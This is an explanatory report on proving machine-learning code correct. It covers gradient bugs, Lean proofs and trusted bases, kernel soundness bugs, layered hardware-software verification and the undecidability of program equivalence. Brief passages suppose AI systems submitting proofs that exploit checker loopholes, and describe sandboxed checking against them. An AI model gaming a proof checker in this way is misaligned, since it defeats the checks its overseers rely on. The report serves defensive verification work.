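# Proving that machine-learning software meets a short specification

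## Background: hidden bugs and machine-checked proofs

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a precise written specification, with a computer checking every step of the proof. Researchers had already applied it to compilers and file systems. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) presented what they describe as its first application to machine learning. Their system, Certigrad, computes the quantities used to adjust a model during training, and comes with a proof that it computes them correctly. The proof covers the training code but not what the trained model has learned.

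### How a learning pipeline trains a model

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. The learning pipeline is the code that turns data and a model definition into a trained model. It runs examples through the model and scores the outputs with a loss, a single number that is smaller when the outputs are closer to the desired ones. Training is a search for parameter values that make the loss small.

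The search relies on the gradient: the rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. If the rate for some parameter is 3, raising that parameter by a tiny amount raises the loss by about three times as much, so the parameter should go down. The simplest update rule is

θ ← θ − α∇L

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and α for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. A pipeline repeats this step many thousands of times.

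Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes the gradient. It treats the model and its loss as a computation graph, a loop-free network of operations that pass values to one another, and works backwards from the loss. Nerrise (2026), in *An Exercise in Backpropagation*, illustrates it with the function f = (x + y)·z at x = −2, y = 5 and z = −4. The forward pass computes the sum, 3, and then the product, −12. The backward pass starts with the multiplication, where f changes at rate −4 (the value of z) as the sum changes, and at rate 3 (the value of the sum) as z changes. Addition passes its rate unchanged to both inputs, so the rates for x and y are both −4. Each backward step uses only the operation's local rule and the rate from the operation after it. This lets the method scale to very large networks, but it also means that one wrong local rule can corrupt the gradient of every parameter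 whose gradient is computed through it.

The same small graph shows how a bug can hide. If f is the loss, one step with α = 0.1 moves x to −1.6, y to 5.4 and z to −4.3, and f falls from −12 to −16.34. If a mistake in the code cuts the connection to x, then x receives a gradient of zero and stays at −2. The other two move as before and f still falls, to −14.62, so someone watching only the loss would think training was working.

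### Why the bugs hide

Programmers usually notice a bug because the program crashes or returns a plainly wrong answer, but a silent bug causes neither. Machine-learning code is unusually prone to silent bugs because, as Gwardys (2026) observes in *torchtest2*, it is numerical code whose correct output nobody knows. No one can say in advance which parameter values a correct run should end with, or exactly how low the loss should go.

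A disappointing result is therefore weak evidence of a bug. A wrong gradient can make training stall, but Selsam and colleagues list other possible causes: noise in the training data, a poor choice of model, a hard optimization problem, a weak search strategy, and numerical instability. Because these are so common, developers tend to blame them first, and a coding error can remain indefinitely. Their example is Theano, an early deep-learning library, in which one model's loss kept diverging in the middle of training. Theano's developers had to run several experiments and compare other systems before they agreed that the most likely cause was a coding error, and they still had not found it when the 2017 paper appeared. Kuhn gives a more everyday case in *Avoiding bugs in machine learning code*, where a classifier scores 0.58 instead of the 0.63 its author expected. The method may not suit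 the data, or the pipeline may be passing it the wrong inputs, and the author cannot tell which from the score alone.

Learning also compensates for mistakes in a way that ordinary software does not. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2019) describes a pipeline that mirrors some training images left to right, to add variety, but does not mirror their labels. The network can still do quite well, because it can learn to detect the mirrored images and flip its answers for them. Karpathy also describes a programmer who means to cap the size of the gradients but caps the loss instead, so training ignores the most unusual examples. Neither bug causes a crash, but the model ends up somewhat worse than it should be.

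Experienced teams make these errors too. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to validate the training of large language models. In September and October 2026 it found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five recent models, and 32 of them were silent. At least 16 of those 32 occurred in runs that had passed a whole-run check, which requires training to follow its recipe and proceed stably to the end. In one case, the code that loaded OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of matrices in all 32 of the model's experts, the sub-networks it divides its work among. The matrices are square, so the swap did not change their shapes. The loss began at 17.08 instead of 1.48, then fell, and the run passed. In another case, the pipeline stored the parameters at such low precision that small updates were lost to rounding. The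 loss looked normal, but 92% of the sampled parameters that a step should have changed kept their old values.

### Testing some inputs

The usual defence against a wrong gradient is to compare it with an independent estimate. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models, includes a tool for this, and PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026) sets out the method. The tool moves an input up by a small amount ε and down by the same amount, and divides the change in the output by the distance between the two points:

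(f(x + ε) − f(x − ε)) / 2ε

It then compares this estimate with the gradient from backpropagation, at the inputs the programmer has supplied.

How much such a test establishes depends on those inputs, as a toy problem from Selsam and colleagues shows. The softplus function, log(1 + exp x), is a smooth curve that is near 0 for very negative x and approaches x when x is large. Its correct gradient is exp x/(1 + exp x). Suppose a programmer writes 1/(1 + exp x) instead.

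| x | Faulty gradient, 1/(1 + exp x) | Correct gradient, exp x/(1 + exp x) |
|---|---|---|
| −π | 0.959 | 0.041 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| π | 0.041 | 0.959 |

The faulty code passes at x = 0. Softplus at ε minus softplus at −ε is exactly ε, so the tool's estimate is exactly 0.5 for any step size, and the match does not depend on rounding. A test at x = π, or at nearly any other point, exposes the error, so the bug is easy to catch by testing at more than one point. It would be harder to notice in training, because the faulty gradient always has the correct sign. A model with a single softplus would still move its parameters in the right direction, but its steps would be about 23 times too small at x = π and 23 times too large at x = −π.

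Real pipelines also have cases like x = 0 that tests can miss. One of the faults that Wen and colleagues found gave a set of parameters in the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash eight times the correct gradient. The framework had split each layer across eight processors and combined their gradients twice. On a single processor, the second combination would have changed nothing, so a test there would have passed.

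Edsger Dijkstra said half a century ago that tests can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. This is slightly exaggerated because, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes, a function with finitely many inputs can be shown correct by trying them all. Softplus on a 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. But two such numbers have about 18 quintillion combinations, and the gradient of a network depends on all its parameters at once.

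Better tests help. Gwardys's torchtest2 library runs 18 checks on a model using one batch of data, and it caught 78% of the bugs he planted in 191 models of kinds it had not been run on before. But he found that a tool that examines the model before training starts could have caught only 3 of 28 real silent bugs that other researchers had reproduced from a programmers' forum.

### Proving a claim for all inputs

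A proof can cover infinitely many inputs because its argument holds for an arbitrary one. Proving something about a program first requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program should do, written separately from how it does it. The implementation is the program that has to satisfy the specification. For the softplus gradient, the specification takes one line: for every real number x, the output at x equals the derivative of log(1 + exp x) at x. This line doesn't give a formula for the derivative, so the implementation has to supply one.

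A formal proof is written in a logical language so exact that a machine can check every step. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, software that holds programs, theorems and proofs together. The main one in this report is Lean, and Selsam and colleagues used an early version of it. A small component of Lean called the kernel checks finished proofs. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, put the kernel's size at about 8,000 lines of code, and programmers have written independent checkers that can confirm its results. The kernel applies the same check whether a proof came from a person, a search program or an AI system, so the method that produced the proof doesn't have to be reliable.

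Selsam and colleagues show an attempt to prove the faulty softplus gradient correct. The user enters commands in Lean, which displays what remains to be proved after each one.

1. The goal at the start is the specification: for every x, the program's output equals the derivative of softplus at x.
2. The user asks Lean to consider an arbitrary real number x, about which the proof may assume nothing further.
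3. Lean replaces the names of the two functions with their definitions. The left side becomes 1/(1 + exp x), and the right side becomes the derivative of log(1 + exp x).
4. Lean applies the standard rules for differentiating logarithms, exponentials, sums and constants. What remains is 1/(1 + exp x) = exp x/(1 + exp x).

The proof stops at this equation. Multiplying both sides by 1 + exp x, which is never zero, gives 1 = exp x, which is true only at x = 0, the one input at which the test passed. The equation therefore cannot be proved for every x, so the program must be wrong. The right-hand side is the formula that the program should have contained. With that formula in place, the same commands succeed, and Lean produces a proof for the kernel to check.

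A failed test is less helpful than a stalled proof for locating a bug. Selsam and colleagues imagine a programmer who works out by hand the average of a certain logarithm under a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². In one dimension the answer is −½(σ² + μ² + log 2π), but the programmer mistakenly writes −μ² instead of +μ². Random sampling shows that the code is wrong, unless μ is 0, but not which line of the algebra contains the mistake. A proof assistant would have rejected the incorrect step. Still, a stalled proof is not always evidence of a bug, because there may be a valid proof that the user hasn't found. The softplus case is clear because the leftover equation is visibly false.

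Step 4 used rules of calculus. Selsam and colleagues didn't build calculus from scratch, but took the basic properties of real numbers and gradients as axioms, which are statements that a proof assumes without proving them. This is risky, as they show with the harmless-looking axiom that x/x = 1 for every x. If x = 0, then 0 = 0·1 = 0·(0/0) = (0·0)/0 = 0/0 = 1. Once 0 equals 1, anything can be proved, including that the faulty softplus gradient is correct, and the kernel would accept the proof. The axiom lacks a precondition, a condition that must hold before a theorem or rule applies, which in this case is x ≠ 0. Rules about gradients have preconditions too. For example, the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients only where both functions have a gradient.

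### What the evidence must answer

Machine-checked proofs are useful for real learning pipelines only if the specification expresses what its author wanted. A kernel can confirm that a proof matches a theorem, but it cannot check whether the theorem matches the author's intention. Freer and Subramanian call this gap specification risk. One of their examples is that Lean's mathematical library defines the derivative of a function as 0 wherever no derivative exists, a convention that keeps theorems short. The function max(0, x), common in neural networks, has a corner at 0 and no derivative there. A program that returns 0 as the derivative at that point would satisfy a specification written with this convention, and a reader could easily take the theorem to mean that a true derivative exists.

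A proof also may not cover the program that actually runs. The softplus proof is about real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The difference is usually slight, and the corrected program correctly returns 0.958576 at π. At x = 1000, however, exp x is too large for the standard 64-bit format. The computer records it as infinity, divides infinity by infinity, and returns an error value instead of a number very close to 1. The program fails there even though the proof of its formula is valid. Selsam and colleagues acknowledge that switching to floating point technically invalidates their specification, but they regard numerical error as a separate and well-understood problem.

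The proof for softplus took a handful of commands, but verifying a whole learning pipeline takes more work. A pipeline contains many operations, and the mathematics behind them has to be formalized before anyone can state what they should compute. Selsam and colleagues reported that the method added substantially to their total workload but made the work less mentally demanding.

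## How a short specification can vouch for a large program

The code of a large program may be too long for anyone to read carefully, while its specification fits in a sentence. In a set of slides, Lean's developers describe an AI system that translated zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean and proved a theorem about the new version. The theorem is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level, provided the data is no larger than a set limit. To believe this, a reader doesn't have to follow the compression code or the proof. The reasoning has four steps:

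1. A sound kernel accepts a proof only if the theorem follows from the axioms.
2. If the axioms are true, the theorem is true as well.
3. The theorem is that, for every input that satisfies the preconditions, the implementation's output meets the specification.
4. If the specification expresses what its author wanted, the implementation does what the author wanted on all those inputs.

Accepting the conclusion means trusting the kernel, the axioms and the specification, but not the implementation or the proof. If the implementation doesn't meet the specification, there is no valid proof that it does, and a sound kernel rejects invalid proofs. The online book *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that the conclusion also doesn't depend on the tool that found the proof.

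### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold. It is larger than the four steps suggest because it also includes the software that translates the theorem a person typed into the form the kernel checks, and whatever runs the finished program.

| Part of the trusted base | What could be wrong | How people check it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, including preconditions | It expresses something its author did not want | Other people read it, prove simple consequences of it, and test it on examples |
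| Axioms | One of them is false | A Lean command lists every axiom behind a theorem |
| Kernel | A bug lets it accept an invalid proof | Independently written kernels check the same proof |
| Translation of the theorem into the kernel's language | The kernel checks a different theorem from the one on the screen | Readers inspect the definitions and notation behind the theorem |
| Compiler, operating system and hardware | They do not run the program as written | Engineers test them, or prove them correct too |

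A person has to read the specification. Freer and Subramanian recommend that someone other than the author read the formal statement before anyone puts effort into a proof. They also suggest proving a few "sanity-check lemmas", easy facts that should follow if the definitions are right. For a sorting program, one such fact is that a list with one element comes back unchanged.

Axioms are easier to audit. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three, all standard and harmless. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians build new objects by treating related ones as equal, as when they construct the integers from pairs of natural numbers. The third picks an element from any collection that has one. Any other axiom on the list is worth questioning. A programmer who hasn't finished a proof can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean treats the gap as an extra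 axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor still shows its check marks beside a theorem if the gap is in another theorem it uses. The list of axioms reveals such gaps. It also shows when a proof relies on running compiled code for speed, which means trusting Lean's compiler too.

Lean translates what people write into the kernel's more basic language, using notation and definitions that may come from other files. In its claims for one of its own verification projects, the Ethereum Foundation notes that a bug in this translation could not make a false statement provable, but could lead the kernel to verify a valid proof of a statement other than the intended one.

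How much of this checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean manual distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in the malicious group. For these it recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain hostile code, then exports the proof and runs the kernel on it outside the sandbox. It also confirms that the submitted theorem matches the trusted one, and its documentation shows how to restrict which axioms the proof may use. According to the manual, the user is still assuming that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator and its sandbox work, that no bug affects every kernel used, and that the trusted file contains the right theorem.

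### Independent kernels

Estimates of the kernel's size vary, partly because there is no sharp boundary between it and the rest of Lean. In the forum thread *Trusted codebase size* (Dvořák and van Doorn, 2025), van Doorn guessed that the official kernel has about 20,000 lines, more than twice Freer and Subramanian's figure, and that the external ones have 6,000 to 8,000. Careful readers can miss bugs in programs of either size, so a second kernel is worth running.

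The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site, runs these kernels on a shared set of test proofs. In February 2026, according to its maintainer Breitner (2026), it had five kernels, three of them complete. By late November it listed 36, counting variants, in languages that included Rust, Haskell and COBOL. The tests then consisted of 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. The official kernel classified all 247 correctly, but nine of the 36 kernels accepted at least one invalid proof. Agreement between two kernels is also weaker evidence if one is based on the other. The Arena's page on the checker lean4lean warns that the checker's author derived it directly from the official kernel, so the two probably share some bugs.

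In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, and the official kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, an account by Lean's developers that the forum user skybrian reposted, traces the error to a missing check on one kind of definition. Anyone who exploited it could prove any statement. Ordinary users would not have run into it, because Lean's front end catches the faulty definition, so an attacker had to send it to the kernel directly. But comparator alone gave no protection, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note for the fix. The developers pushed the fix one hour after receiving the report.

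The same false proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda did perform the missing check, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof filled the unchecked spot with an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. The second kernel still made the attack harder, because the proof had to exploit different bugs in two programs, and nanoda's bug was already fixed in the current version. The Lean Language Reference describes a less reassuring case, another kernel bug where nanoda and the official kernel accepted the same bogus proof. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have that bug, despite its shared ancestry.

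These attacks are a concern for anyone who accepts proofs from strangers or from AI systems that might exploit a loophole. For programmers who are honestly trying to verify their own learning pipeline, a mistake in the specification is a more likely problem, and checking the proof with more kernels will not reveal it.

### Weak specifications, empty preconditions and false axioms

Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. Adding "with the same elements" excludes this program but doesn't say whether repeats count. If they don't, a program given the list 3, 1, 3 could return 1, 3. The specification must therefore require each element to appear as many times in the output as in the input. For a list of numbers, only one output meets both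 requirements, so every program that meets the specification returns the right answer.

The zlib theorem leaves more behavior unspecified. It does not require the compressed data to be smaller than the input, so a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. Lean's developers report that the translated library also passed zlib's test suite, which is evidence about behavior the theorem doesn't cover.

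A stronger specification is often a longer one. The essay *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* notes that a verified C compiler needs a formal description of the C language, which is very long, and that long specifications have bugs just as long programs do. F* is another language for verified programs. In its *A Verified TLS-1.3 Client and Server*, the specification of a demonstration calculator server took a few dozen lines, but even a limited version of TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections, took a few thousand. The developers therefore test whether their program can communicate with other people's implementations of TLS, because a program that met a wrong specification would probably fail to. Gradient code is a more favorable case because, once its specification defines the loss, "the output is the derivative of the loss" is equally short for a small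 model and a large one.

A precondition can also make a theorem worthless. A statement of the form "if the input satisfies P, the output satisfies Q" is true whenever no input satisfies P. Suppose a theorem about code that processes ten probabilities requires each to be greater than 0 and their sum to be 0, where the author meant to write 1. No ten numbers satisfy both conditions, so the theorem is true of every program, including one that returns random numbers, and the kernel will accept a proof of it that uses no suspicious axioms. The author can catch such mistakes by proving separately that at least one input satisfies the preconditions. Here the author would try ten entries of 0.1, find that they sum to 1, and notice the error.

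One example shows only that the preconditions can be met. They may still exclude the inputs that matter in practice. A theorem about gradients might require the loss to have a derivative everywhere, which is reasonable for many functions, but the theorem would then not apply to most networks that use max(0, x), because that function has no derivative at 0.

A weak specification or an empty precondition yields a true theorem that means little, but a false axiom lets people prove false theorems. For example, adding the axiom "x/x = 1 for all x" to Lean makes it easy to prove that 0 = 1. Lean's mathematical library defines x/0 as 0 for every number x, so 0/0 = 0, but the axiom gives 0/0 = 1.

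The library avoids the contradiction because it does not assume the rule x/x = 1 but proves it as a theorem with the precondition x ≠ 0. Defining x/0 as 0 is safe because the definition only names a function that exists, the one that returns the ordinary quotient when the divisor is not 0 and returns 0 when it is. Lean functions must return something for every input of the right type, and 0 is a convenient choice. Some familiar laws hold without exception. For example, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds even when c is 0, because both sides are 0. Other laws need a precondition, such as (a/b)·b = a, which fails when a is 1 and b is 0 because the left side is 0.

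The zero that the library assigns to a missing derivative is safe for the same reason, but anyone writing a specification has to watch for it. Freer and Subramanian's example is the rule that the derivative of xᵖ is p·xᵖ⁻¹. Lean's library has a version with no preconditions and another that requires x ≠ 0 or p ≥ 1. They differ for the square root (p = ½), which has no derivative at x = 0 because its graph is vertical there. The first version still holds at that point, because Lean assigns 0 both to the missing derivative and to 0 raised to the power −½, so the equation reduces to 0 = 0. The second version establishes that a derivative exists, and its preconditions exclude this case. Someone specifying gradient code in Lean would want the second version.

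Libraries that build their mathematics from definitions have fewer axioms to get wrong than Certigrad, which assumed its calculus.

### Proving several layers together

A proof about source code relies on a compiler and a processor to run that code faithfully. Engineers can prove those correct too, but each proof needs a specification, and the definition of a programming language can fill a book when the specification of a program takes a page. Proving more layers would therefore seem to add more places for a mistake. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, argues in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* that it can have the opposite effect. In simplified form, the argument combines three theorems:

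- The program meets its specification, if the programming language works as its definition describes.
- The compiler produces machine code that does what the program does, if the processor executes instructions as the definition of the machine language describes.
- The processor's design executes instructions in that way, if the circuits work as the definition of the hardware language describes.

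Together they imply that the processor design, running the compiled program, meets the program's specification as long as the circuits work as described. The definitions of the programming language and the machine language were intermediate steps in the proof and don't appear in the result, so an auditor doesn't need to read them. Only the program's specification and the description of the circuits remain in the trusted base.

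If the definition of the programming language mistakenly guarantees something that the compiler doesn't provide, the compiler's proof fails. If it mistakenly leaves out something that the program needs, the program's proof fails. If both proofs succeed despite a mistake in the definition, the mistake doesn't affect the final theorem. Chlipala adds that it could still matter for something the theorem doesn't cover, such as the program's running time.

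This protection depends on joining the proofs. Erbsen warns in *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components* that proving adjacent components separately does not rule out bugs in how they interact. Chlipala gives the example of undefined behavior, which covers actions on which a language places no requirements at all. In C, reading the 101st element of a sequence of 100 is undefined. This lets the compiler optimize a program without determining whether it ever makes such a read, which no compiler can do for every program.

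Suppose one team proves an application correct using a language definition in which such a read returns a safe default value, while another team proves a compiler correct using a definition in which the read is undefined. Both proofs are valid, but the compiler may alter any code that follows the read, and may even delete a safety check that the application needs. A joint proof would force the teams to settle on one definition. They would then have to prove that the application never performs the read, if it is undefined, or that the compiler supplies the default value, if the definition requires one.

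Chlipala and his collaborators have applied the method to two small devices. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) describes the software behind a lightbulb that people can switch over the internet. The team represented the application, the device drivers, the compiler and the processor as a single mathematical object in Coq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, and proved that the whole works correctly. The processor uses RISC-V, an open standard for machine instructions, and runs on a reconfigurable chip. In a talk about the project, *The Verified IoT Lightbulb*, Chlipala, Erbsen and Gruetter (2020) explained that they had also run the proved software on conventional hardware and conventional software on the proved hardware, and that both combinations worked. This is useful evidence about the specification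 between hardware and software, because a badly unrealistic one would probably have caused a failure in one of these tests.

The other device opens and closes a garage door made of Lego, and only the holder of a private cryptographic key can operate it. Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, proved all of its software correct but not its processor, so the definition of the machine language stays in the trusted base. The final theorem concerns machine code, network packets and the elliptic-curve mathematics that the cryptography depends on. The team used several programming languages and verification tools, but of these, only Coq's kernel has to be correct for the theorem to hold.

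Other researchers had joined layers before, including Loow, Kumar and colleagues (2019), who showed how to obtain a single theorem about a verified compiler running on a verified processor. But the lightbulb paper describes earlier efforts as simplified, with restricted interaction, invented instruction sets or unrealistic input and output. The lightbulb and garage-door systems are realistic but small. The garage-door server does little more than flip one stored bit when it receives a properly authenticated message. Erbsen says the wider effort took several people several years.

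A learning pipeline has many more layers between the definition of a model and the chips that train it. The top-level specification might be that each training step uses the gradient of a stated loss, and the bottom layer would be a definition of the chips' instructions. A proof connecting the two would remove the need to trust the layers in between. One obstacle resembles the disagreement about undefined behavior. A theorem about gradients over real numbers can't be combined directly with a compiler theorem about floating-point numbers, so a joint proof would also have to bound the rounding error in the result.

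### The gaps that a proof leaves

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests Python programs on randomly generated inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), he distinguishes four levels. Properties are what should always or never be true, a specification describes what the system does, an implementation does it, and reality is what people ultimately care about. He sees a substantial difficulty in getting from each level to the next. For the garage door, the property is that only the owner can open it, the specification is a formal relation between network packets and one stored bit, the implementation is machine code, and the reality is the physical door.

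A proof can show that an implementation meets its specification for every input that satisfies the preconditions. It can also help show that the specification captures a desired property, if someone can state that property precisely. Freer and Subramanian do this for a toy access-control program that reads a list of decisions to allow or deny a request. They prove from the program's definition that inserting a denial anywhere in the list always leads to a denial, which is the property an administrator would care about.

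Many properties are harder to state. *Correct and Computable Specifications in Lean* (Sorensen, 2026) lists financial programs on blockchains that behaved as written and still lost their users' money. In 2022, for instance, an attacker used a momentary loan to gain a voting supermajority in the Beanstalk project, which lost about $77 million. Hatfield-Dodds cites a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Biologists don't yet know what much of human DNA and RNA does, so nobody could write that specification.

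Proving more layers narrows the gap between implementation and reality, because the final theorem then concerns machine code or circuits instead of source code. Testing is still needed to connect the lowest specification to physical hardware. Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of a security research group at Cambridge, describes executable specifications of processor instructions. Engineers generate tests from the specification and check whether the hardware design gives the same results. This can expose a mismatch, but only in the cases they test.

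Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be used alongside other safety methods, and he objects to claims that it could replace them. A proof about effects in the world needs a model of the world, and that model may not be accurate. He would rather people ask directly what might go wrong. Chlipala accepts that getting the top specification right remains hard, so the two disagree less than the title of the talk suggests. Hatfield-Dodds worries mostly about the two ends of a system, and Chlipala's argument removes specifications from the middle. Even the lightbulb's proof covers only its digital parts, so it would still be valid if the bulb had burned out.

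## Why no general checker exists, yet particular transformations can be proved

Before training begins, a learning pipeline's software usually rewrites the researcher's program. It merges operations, drops repeated work and reorders calculations so that the program runs faster. Rewriting a program into another that should compute the same thing is called a program transformation. Its specification is very short: for every input, the new program gives the same output as the old one.

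Mathematicians have proved that no tool can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they meet this specification. But their theorems rule out only a method that works for all programs, and engineers have proved many particular transformations correct, including nearly all of those in a C compiler that the aviation industry uses.

### The equivalence problem

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output on every input. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case correctly. The classic example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops on a given input.

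Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input. Suppose such a program H existed. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program as input and uses H to find out whether that program halts on its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D runs on its own text, it therefore halts if and only if H outputs no. H is wrong about D in either case, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

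The equivalence problem inherits this difficulty:

1. Take any program P, with its input built in.
2. Let A be the program that ignores its input n and returns 0.
3. Let B be the program that, on input n, runs P for n steps. B returns 1 if P has halted by then, and 0 otherwise.
4. If P never halts, B returns 0 for every n, so A and B are equivalent.
5. If P halts after k steps, B returns 1 whenever n is at least k, so A and B are not equivalent.

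A tool that decided equivalence could therefore decide whether P halts, by comparing A with B. Since nothing can decide that for every P, no such tool exists.

No general checker exists even for programs that, like A and B, stop on every input. If two such programs differ, trying n = 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually reveal it. If they agree, the search runs forever without proving it, and agreement is what the user of a transformation wants to confirm. Real computers have finite memory, so brute force could settle the question in principle, but it is little help in practice. If n is a 64-bit number, checking every input could mean running P for 18 quintillion steps.

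### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a much more general result. In modern terms, if a property depends only on what a program computes rather than on its text, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. "Returns the square of its input" is such a property, and so is "is equivalent to Q" for any particular program Q. Even a checker built only for Q therefore cannot decide, for every possible replacement, whether it is equivalent to Q.

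A tool that could tell whether any given program squares its input could also tell whether any program P halts. We could give the tool a new program that takes a number n, runs P, and then returns n². This program squares its input if P halts, and never returns anything if P doesn't. Small changes to the argument cover the other properties.

The theorem does not apply to properties of the text, such as whether a program contains a division. It also assumes a language that can express any program. Among programs that are certain to halt, some properties of behavior become decidable. For instance, running such a program is enough to find out whether it returns 0 on input 0. Equivalence remains undecidable, as A and B show. Rice stated his theorem for the sets of numbers that programs can list, and he showed that restricting it to programs that always halt does not help in this form either.

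The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs. Rice added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

### What undecidability implies

A checker is sound if its definite answers are always right. A sound equivalence checker must sometimes answer "don't know" or run forever. It can still be useful if it rarely answers "don't know", but not if it does so on most real programs. The theorem doesn't determine how often this happens.

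Proof assistants face a limit too. If a sound proof system with machine-checkable proofs could prove every true equivalence between A and a program like B, then someone could decide the halting problem by running P while searching all possible proofs, in order of length, for one that A and B are equivalent. Eventually, either P would halt or the proof would turn up. No procedure can decide the halting problem, so there is some P that never halts, and for which A and B are equivalent, but the system cannot prove that they are.

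Kurt Gödel's work gives an example. Suppose a program P searches all Lean proofs for a proof that 0 = 1. If Lean's logic is consistent, P never halts, but nobody can prove this from Lean's own axioms. Adding an axiom could settle the question for this P, but the larger system would have its own unprovable equivalences.

Engineers can still prove that the transformations they write are correct. Proving that A and B are equivalent is hard because their equivalence depends on whether P halts. By contrast, replacing 2·x with x + x has a one-line justification that holds wherever the expression appears, even inside P. B gives the same outputs before and after this change whether or not P halts, so the proof doesn't require knowing which. A proof that a transformation is correct has to account only for what the transformation alters.

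### Proving a rule once

The expression x·y + x·z takes two multiplications, and the equal expression x·(y + z) takes one. If the letters stand for large matrices, for which multiplying costs far more than adding, the second version needs about half the work. An optimizer can apply this rule throughout an expression made of variables, constants, sums and products:

- It leaves a variable or constant unchanged.
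- For a product a·b, it optimizes a and b separately and multiplies the results.
- For a sum a + b, it optimizes both parts. If the results have the forms p·q and p·r, with the same p, it returns p·(q + r). Otherwise it returns the sum of the results.

The theorem to prove is that, for every expression and every choice of real numbers for its variables, the optimized expression has the same value as the original. There are infinitely many expressions, so the proof uses induction. The proof first shows that the theorem holds for the smallest expressions, and then that it holds for any larger expression if it holds for that expression's parts.

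1. Variables and constants don't change, so their values don't either.
2. The optimized parts of a product have the same values as the original parts, so the product does too. The same is true of a sum with no common factor.
3. In a sum with a common factor, the parts have the values p·q and p·r. The distributive law gives p·q + p·r = p·(q + r).

Suppose the programmer forgot the check that both products begin with the same factor. The optimizer would then turn p·q + s·r into p·(q + r). The proof would fail at the third step, because the two expressions are not equal in general. If p = 1, q = 0, s = 2 and r = 1, the original is 2 and the replacement is 1.

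Like the softplus proof, this proof applies to real numbers, and the rule can fail in floating-point arithmetic. If x and y are both 10²⁰⁰ and z is −10²⁰⁰, both products are too large to store, so the original returns an error value, but the factored version returns 0.

Certigrad's developers proved optimizations of computation graphs in this way, and CompCert's developers extended the method to almost an entire compiler. CompCert translates C into assembly language, a readable form of a processor's instructions, through a series of passes that each simplify or optimize the program. Its developers wrote most of it in Coq, where they proved that each pass preserves the behavior of every program it accepts. In the manual's example of the induction, they assume that the compiler handles a and b correctly and use that to prove that it handles a + b correctly. The proofs for the separate passes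 combine into a theorem about the whole sequence, as they did for the layers of the lightbulb system.

That theorem requires slightly less than equivalence. If the compiler finishes without reporting an error, the compiled program behaves as the source program allows, or improves on it by replacing undefined behavior with something definite. Behavior here means input, output and whether the program stops, but not its speed or memory use. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) explains why requiring identical behavior would be too strict. C permits several orders of evaluation, and a compiler has to choose one. A compiler may also delete a division whose result the program never uses, and if that division was by zero, the compiled program runs where the source program could have crashed.

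Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem. Only testing and use can show that CompCert accepts the programs people need and produces reasonably fast code. According to the manual, its code runs about 10% slower than code from GCC, a standard compiler, at GCC's first optimization level. CompCert does not yet optimize loops. The CompCert project announced in March 2026 that the compiler had qualified for use on critical flight software in ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. About 10% of CompCert's algorithms still have no proof, including some early simplifications and the final steps that turn assembly language into an executable file.

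### Checking each output

The main drawback of proving a compiler correct is that every change to the compiler may require a change to the proof. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, in *Translation Validation* (1998), warned that this tends to freeze the compiler's design. They proposed checking each translation the compiler produces instead of proving the compiler. An analyzer compares the source program with the output and returns either a counterexample, where the two behave differently, or a detailed proof, which a much simpler program then checks.

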